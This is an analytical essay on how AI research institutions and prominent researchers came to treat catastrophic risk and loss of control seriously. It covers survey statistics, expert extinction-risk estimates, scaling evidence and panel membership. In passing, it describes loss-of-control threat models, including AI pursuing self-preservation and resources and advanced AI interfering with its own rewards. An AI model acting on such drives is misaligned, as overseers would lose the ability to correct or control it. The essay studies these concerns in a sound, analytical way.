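where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when p is one half. With n = 160, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/160), or about 0.077, which is nearly 8 percentage points. For the 75% who chose misinformation it is a little under 7 points, so the true share would probably lie between 68% and 82%. The 55.63% who wanted better coordination could represent anything from 48% to 63%, so even the claim that a majority wanted it is uncertain.

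### Why self-selection matters more

That calculation assumes a random sample, but people chose whether to fill in AAAI's questionnaire and which topics to answer, so those with strong feelings about a topic were probably more likely to take part.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the 475 respondents thought regulation was a key strategy, and 45% of these supporters chose the ethics questions but only 22.5% of the others did. About 107 supporters and 53 others would then answer, and the published result would be 67% support. That is an error of 17 points, more than twice the margin of error from random sampling. Collecting ten times as many replies would cut the margin to about 2.5 points but would not reduce the 17-point error.

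At least 89 of the 475 respondents wanted the two research communities to coordinate, but 315 skipped the question. Support among all respondents was 19% if none of those 315 agreed and 85% if all of them did. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the published figures can't narrow the range without assumptions about who chose which topic.

The Müller and Bostrom survey had already shown the problem of self-selection. According to Walsh, 64% of those at the AGI conference replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited. The people most interested in human-level AI were the most likely to answer questions about it, and they gave earlier dates. In the 2025 report, both the chapter on embodied AI and *AI Perception vs. Reality* included a warning about self-selection, but most of the press coverage left it out.

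### Surveys that did ask about extinction

None of the published answers on AGI, ethics and safety, agents or evaluation is about the probability of extinction or of people losing control of AI. The closest question was whether researchers should halt research until it was safe. AAAI's survey therefore cannot confirm or contradict Conitzer and Russell's argument about loss of control.

The research group that summarized Etzioni's poll ran the largest survey to ask directly about long-term AI risk in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published at six leading venues, including the AAAI conference and IJCAI, so they overlapped with AAAI's community. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10%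 chance.

One result suggests treating the exact numbers with caution. A separate group of respondents gave a median answer of 10% to a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Mentioning control probably brought the danger to mind, and few researchers had a settled number to report.

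The same survey shows why support for AI research is a poor guide to how much someone fears catastrophe. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. The 70% who opposed a halt in AAAI's survey could easily include many people with similar views.

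Critics doubted that the 2023 respondents represented the field. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the organisers had left out conferences devoted to ethics, including one that AAAI runs jointly with ACM. She ignored her own invitation, as she generally does with strangers' emails asking her to do more work. About 15% of those invited took part. Researchers who worry about extinction may have been more likely to reply, but those who dismiss the risk may also have wanted to say so, and the low response rate does not show which effect was larger.

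Newer surveys are smaller or cover other topics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, who fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Conitzer and Russell's point about self-preservation and resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, but a single survey cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry go and read them.

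In another survey of AI researchers, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said that it should, Tech Brew reported in April 2025. This fits AAAI's results, since a researcher can oppose both halting AI development and rushing it. Those who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks. This complicates the alternative headline Dafoe and Russell proposed for Etzioni's poll, because a fellow who expected superintelligence eventually may have looked forward to it.

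### The scaling answer and later evidence

The 76% who doubted scaling made a prediction that later evidence can begin to test, but the question was ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" might have meant larger versions of the chatbots people knew in 2024, or it might have included reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These models already existed, and the panel's own chapter on reasoning discussed them. The prediction is much safer under the first reading.

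Research since then suggests that reasoning models changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onward: a general capability index, a mathematics index, and the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted these three measures best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others.

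This result partly supports the sceptics, since the extra speed did not come from size alone. But the change came quickly and was an addition to neural networks. Anyone who took the 76% to mean that AI would stall until researchers found a completely different approach was misled.

Two publications from later in November 2026 are at odds with the AI100 panel's view that scaling is running into limits, which supports the sceptics. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's pretraining loss over time, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

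The AI100 panel could be right that data and computing power are limited, and models could still improve faster than ever. Under the standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss requires more data and computing power than the last, so scaling alone should have produced a slowdown. A sharp acceleration suggests that OpenAI found better methods and got more out of the resources it had. OpenAI's record covers only its own models, tested on its own code, so it does not show that every laboratory has made the same gains.

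Gizmodo reported that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expected much slower progress towards superintelligence than the heads of AI companies had promised. Those executives have products to sell, so a lower forecast from independent experts deserves attention. But Henry Kautz, who led the chapter on factuality in AAAI's 2025 report, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that their perception was behind the technology by "about a year or two".

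Kautz's remark also bears on the survey's result on public perception of AI. Of those who answered that question, 79% said that public perception did not match reality. Brooks took this to mean that people expected too much of AI, but the question did not ask in which direction people were wrong. Respondents also backed a public repository of AI predictions, with regular checks of their accuracy. The chapter puts support at 59%, though its figures for agreement and strong agreement add up to 69%. Such a repository could have recorded what each sceptic meant by "current AI approaches" and by what date they expected to be proved right.

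## Whether the institutions moved with eminent researchers

AAAI's and AI100's panels grew more concerned about long-term risk between 2009 and 2026. Over the same years, several of the world's best-known AI researchers publicly warned of catastrophe. The institutions may have followed these researchers, the panels' membership may have changed, or the researchers and institutions may both have reacted to better AI.

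Advances in AI are the best-supported explanation for the institutions' shift. The choice of authors also mattered for the 2025 AAAI report, because two researchers who were already worried about AI risk led its safety chapter. There is little sign that AAAI followed eminent researchers towards a pause or a ban.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
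|---|---|
| Institutions followed prominent researchers | Institutional texts change soon after famous researchers speak out, and adopt their proposals |
| Different people sat on the panels | People who served on both panels keep their views, and newcomers write the more worried passages |
| Individuals and institutions both reacted to better AI | The same people grow more worried as AI improves, and give its progress as their reason |

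More than one explanation can be true. For example, a researcher startled by a new model may sign a letter, persuade colleagues and later be invited to join a panel. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different things, such as an institution losing interest in superintelligence while AI is improving.

### A timeline of individuals and institutions

Stuart Russell began to campaign publicly in 2014. He, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in a British newspaper that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last.

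Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, took up the subject in 2023. Bengio signed the pause letter in March, and Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. Both then signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio went further and supported a ban on developing superintelligence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

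| Date | Prominent individuals | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | McAllester expects an AI "chain reaction" | AAAI's first panel is sceptical of large-scale loss of control |
| 2014–2015 | Russell warns the public; Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman sign a letter calling for safety research | AAAI's magazine prints the letter |
| 2016 | Etzioni places superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon | AI100 sees no imminent threat; an IEEE draft includes a chapter on superintelligence |
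| 2019 | Russell publishes *Human Compatible* | IEEE's finished guide appears to have no such chapter |
| 2021 | | AI100 calls worry about superintelligence premature |
| March 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Mackworth, Selman and Stone sign the pause letter | |
| April 2023 | Nineteen AAAI presidents sign a milder letter in a personal capacity | |
| May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Horvitz and Selman sign the extinction statement | |
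| June 2023 | | BCS denies an existential threat; ACM's policy council warns of catastrophic harm |
| March 2025 | | AAAI's second panel publishes an argument for loss of control |
| October 2025 | Hinton and Bengio support a ban on superintelligence | |
| November 2026 | | AI100 finds that risks once seen as science fiction are emerging |

Russell's campaign was slow to influence AAAI, which suggests that the society did not simply follow prominent researchers. *AI Magazine* printed his research agenda in 2015, but an AAAI panel did not argue that loss of control was a risk until ten years later. In between, AI100 twice gave reassuring answers about long-term risk.

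June 2023 is a better test. BCS and ACM had seen the same new models and signatures from the same eminent researchers, yet BCS denied the danger while ACM's policy council warned of catastrophic harm. Neither better AI nor eminent names can explain this difference, so who wrote each text must also have mattered.

IEEE's record fits neither explanation well. Its 2016 and 2017 drafts had a chapter on superintelligence, which IEEE seems to have dropped by 2019, although AI had improved and Russell was still campaigning.

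Institutions are slow, so the 2023 statements could still have influenced AAAI's 2025 report. But the report did not call for a pause, the signatories' main demand, even in the chapter by Vincent Conitzer and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter.

Opinion among its members may have discouraged AAAI from calling for a halt, since most of those who answered the question in its survey opposed one. The American public seems more willing to stop. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults, reported by SiliconANGLE, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either banned or suspended until someone proved it safe. But the two questions differ, since a person could support ordinary AI research and oppose building anything superhuman.

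### Which AAAI presidents signed

At least three former AAAI presidents signed one or both of the 2023 statements. Machine Learning Times' *Breaking News* lists Alan Mackworth, president from 2005 to 2007, among the early signatories of the pause letter. Eric Horvitz (2007–2009) signed the extinction statement, and Bart Selman (2020–2022) signed both. These signature lists are incomplete, so other presidents may also have signed.

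All three men also signed the AAAI presidents' letter of April 2023, which did not mention a pause. Within ten weeks, Selman had signed a call for a pause, the AAAI letter, and a warning about extinction.

Horvitz and Selman had chaired the 2009 panel. David McAllester, who led its subgroup on loss of control, is on the Center for AI Safety's list, as is Selman. The three people most responsible for the panel's work on the subject therefore all came to support treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

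McAllester had been worried since at least 2009, so his signature doesn't indicate a change of mind. Horvitz and Selman could also defend both texts, because an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it is bad enough. But their advice on communicating with the public had clearly changed. In 2009 they reported a recommendation to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely, and in 2023 they joined a public warning.

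### How much a signature reveals

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter described.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted it to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or to make regulators act. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and learning in South Africa, had a reason closer to long-term risk. He said engineers usually fix software after it fails, but with AI there might be only one chance to get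 something right.

The sample is small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the interviews show that some people signed the pause letter without expecting a catastrophe. Peter Stone's signature is therefore only weak evidence that he had abandoned the conclusion of the AI100 panel he chaired in 2016, which found no imminent threat from AI.

The extinction statement is stronger evidence because it is a single sentence, so nobody could sign it while disagreeing with most of the text. Its organisers also confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But the statement doesn't mention loss of control, so someone could sign it entirely out of concern about how people might misuse AI. Phillip Isola of MIT told Struckman and Kupiec that he worried most about countries turning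 AI into a weapon, and he later signed the extinction statement too.

### The two AAAI panels compared by name

Each panel had 25 members, including its chairs. Seven people served on both: Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Milind Tambe. The other 18 members of the second panel were new. The table shows who is known to have signed either of the 2023 statements.

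| | Only on the 2008–2009 panel | On both panels | Only on the 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| Known signatories | McAllester, Michael Wellman | Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone | Conitzer, Russell |

At least six members of each panel signed. The newcomers and the people they replaced each include two known signatories, whereas the newcomers should include more if the change in membership were the whole explanation. These counts are minimums, and complete lists could raise them. The first panel's members also signed in 2023, many years after their meeting.

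A simple formula shows what this comparison leaves out. Suppose someone had measured each panelist's concern about long-term risk on the same scale in both years. The change in the panel's average would be

(7/25) × A + (18/25) × (N − L),

where A is the average change among the seven who served twice, N is the newcomers' average in 2025, and L is the departing members' average in 2009. The difference N − L could be large because the newcomers were unusually worried people, or because AI researchers in general had become more worried since 2009. To separate these possibilities, one would need to know what the 18 departing members thought in 2025.

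A few people in important positions can also matter more than an average. Russell and Conitzer were new to the panel, and Francesca Rossi, who selected its members, had them chair the safety chapter. Two of the outside contributors to the chapter on AGI, Bengio and Peter Norvig, had signed the extinction statement. Carles Sierra, who contributed to the chapter on agents, had signed the pause letter while president of EurAI, the European association for AI.

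The two reports also had different formats. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman summarised the opinion of the whole panel, so McAllester's dissent did not appear. In 2025 the chairs of each chapter could argue for their own views. Had the first panel worked that way, McAllester might have published an argument for the AI chain reaction under AAAI's name. Some of the contrast between the reports may therefore come from how the presidents organised the work rather than from a change in what AI researchers believed.

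### The seven who served twice

These seven people provide the best available check on whether individuals changed their minds.

| Panelist | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dietterich | Saw no evidence in 2014 that runaway self-improvement was likely; called for research in 2015 | Signed the presidents' letter; contributed to an international report on AI safety |
| Etzioni | Polled AAAI fellows in 2016 to challenge Bostrom's evidence | Served on the 2025 panel |
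| Horvitz | Did not believe in 2015 that a long-term loss of control would happen | Signed the presidents' letter and the extinction statement |
| Mackworth | Served on the 2009 panel | Signed the pause letter and the presidents' letter; saw no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities |
| Selman | Reported a change of sentiment among researchers around 2014 | Signed the pause letter, the presidents' letter and the extinction statement |
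| Stone | Chaired the AI100 panel of 2016 | Signed the pause letter |
| Tambe | Led the 2009 subgroup on shorter-term challenges; served on the AI100 panel of 2016 | Served on the 2025 panel |

Horvitz seems to have changed the most. He had direct experience of the new models from co-writing *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an early study of GPT-4 that the pause letter cited as evidence that AI was approaching human ability. This fits the explanation that individuals reacted to better AI. Microsoft may also have influenced him, since he was its chief scientific officer and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed the extinction statement.

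Stone's case shows how much an individual's position can differ from an institution's. He listed himself on the pause letter as chair of AI100, whose most recent panel had called worry about superintelligence premature. AI100's next panel, which Stone did not lead, reported three and a half years after the letter.

Dietterich's position changed less visibly. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists him and Russell as authors. Such a report brings together people who disagree, so his participation shows only that he considered the subject worth studying, as he had already argued in 2015.

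Etzioni was the most prominent sceptic of the seven. In 2020 he proposed watching for "canaries", advances such as fully self-driving cars that would give early warning of human-level AI. His scepticism was therefore at least partly about timing, and better AI could give him a reason to reconsider. Serving on the 2025 panel does not show that he or Tambe reconsidered, because the panel also included Rodney Brooks, who has warned about hype.

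At least four of the seven signed a 2023 statement, so a change of members cannot be the whole explanation. Better AI could be an explanation even if the seven did not all respond the same way, since people can see the same progress and disagree about what will follow.

### Selman's account of the change

The earliest direct evidence about why opinions changed comes from Selman's slides, written about five years after the 2009 panel. He reported a change in sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", who thought progress was speeding up dramatically. The main reason he gave was machine perception, because computers were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work.

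Better perception made older methods for planning, reasoning and learning more useful. These methods required a description of the world, which robots could not reliably produce. Once a program could recognise objects in a camera image, a planner could decide what to do with them. Selman's example was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. The robots learned to recognise human activities from video, anticipated what people would do, and planned sequences of hundreds of actions.

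Selman also listed other causes. The main ideas behind neural networks dated from the 1980s but had needed far more data and computing power to work. Crowdsourcing gave machines information about how people understand the world, and companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field. He expected combining existing techniques to be "a game changer".

Selman also thought important questions remained open, including one about common sense. He illustrated it with a sentence he credited to Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows that "it" means the table because Styrofoam is weak. Language models can now easily work out what "it" means in such sentences, so one of his reasons for uncertainty has largely gone.

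All the causes on Selman's list are technical or commercial, and none is a warning from a famous colleague. He mentioned Russell only for the idea of making AI friendly by design. This is good evidence that researchers changed their minds because AI improved, though Selman gave no figures for how many did, and people do not always know what persuaded them. Russell may also have influenced Selman's later views, since in 2016 Selman helped found the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that Russell leads.

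Selman added that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching but had not agreed on what to do about it. That helps explain why AAAI adopted no new position at the time, since members who agree that a danger is growing may still disagree about regulation, research funding or a pause.

### AAAI's conferences, publications and awards

An association can change what it publishes and rewards without adopting a position. AAAI and ACM have run a joint conference on AI, ethics and society since 2018. Conitzer and Russell wrote in the AAAI report that such conferences grew out of concern about immediate harms, and that this concern had somewhat more support among academics than speculation about the future did.

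Research on catastrophe nevertheless appeared in AAAI's publications before eminent researchers signed public statements in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited two such papers from 2022. One, from the joint conference, considered whether current and near-term AI might increase existential risk. The other, in *AI Magazine*, examined how advanced AI might interfere with the rewards meant to guide it. In these cases the letter drew on AAAI's publications, the reverse of what one would expect if the association were only following prominent signatories.

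The conference programme changed too. AAAI's main conference in February 2023 had a special track of papers on safe and robust AI, which were due the previous summer, before ChatGPT appeared. By itself the track is weak evidence of concern about long-term risk, because "robust" usually means that a system can handle unusual or hostile inputs. The 2025 conference had a special track on AI alignment, which is much more closely related to loss of control.

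AAAI's proceedings site now also hosts *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that countries stop advancing dangerous AI capabilities while people keep access to today's safe applications. The institute has warned about superintelligence for many years. AAAI does not endorse the papers it publishes, but hosting this one shows that the subject is now open to discussion there.

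In 2025 AAAI gave Russell its award for AI that benefits humanity, citing his leadership in creating the field of AI safety. This is the clearest sign that the association valued his safety work, but AAAI could honor that work without sharing his opinion about the size of the danger. Its other awards that year had different purposes. AIhub's *Congratulations to the AAAI2025 award winners* (2025) reported that Subbarao Kambhampati, a fellow panelist, had won an educator's award partly for engaging the public on AI's effects on society.

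At least three of the 16 voting members of AAAI's current Executive Council took part in the 2025 report. AAAI lists Stephen Smith as president, Rossi as past president and Michael Wooldridge, who led the 2026 AI100 panel, as president-elect. Joydeep Biswas, another member of the 2025 panel, is a councilor. A proposal for an official position would therefore reach people who already know the arguments.

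### How far the evidence separates the explanations

Improvements in AI explain more than any other factor. They account for the change among people who served on both panels, and they fit AI100's change between 2021 and 2026. Selman gave them as his main reason, and Conitzer and Russell also pointed to them. But they cannot explain why BCS and ACM disagreed in June 2023, or why the change Selman described around 2014 took so long to appear in an AAAI report.

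The choice of authors helps fill those gaps. Rossi gave safety its own chapter, with two chairs who had signed both 2023 statements. The panel on the future of AI research could instead have given safety a few cautious paragraphs, perhaps written by different chairs. A reader who knew only that the two chairs had signed could have predicted much of the chapter's content.

Prominent researchers probably had some influence, more by making the subject respectable than by setting AAAI's policy. After Bengio and Hinton spoke out, other academics risked less by speculating about the future. Russell's prominence in AI safety also made him an obvious choice to write about it, so it is hard to separate the influence of famous researchers from the choice of authors.

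ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and the pause letter came out about a week later. Because these events came so close together, anything an institution published afterwards could be a response to the models, to the letter's signatories or to both.

### Records that would settle the question

Rossi's invitations and correspondence would show whether she chose Russell and Conitzer because of their warnings, and whether anyone with the opposite view declined to take part. Drafts of the safety chapter would show whether other panelists softened or strengthened it. Emails from before the 2009 meeting could show how many members shared McAllester's concern at the time.

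AAAI's presidential addresses, including any from 2026, would show how its leaders explained their priorities to members. The Executive Council's minutes might record why AAAI created the tracks on safety and alignment. If councilors discussed the growing number of papers on these subjects, AAAI was probably responding to its researchers. If they discussed the 2023 statements, the signatories would deserve more of the credit for the tracks.

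The most useful new evidence would come from a short questionnaire asking the surviving members of both panels how likely they consider a catastrophe, how likely they considered it in 2009, and what changed their minds. Their memories of 2009 would be unreliable, but their present views would supply what the comparison of the panels lacks. If the members who left after 2009 are now as worried as the newcomers, the change of membership explains little of the difference between the panels. If they are still as sceptical as their panel was, Rossi's choice of people explains much more of it.
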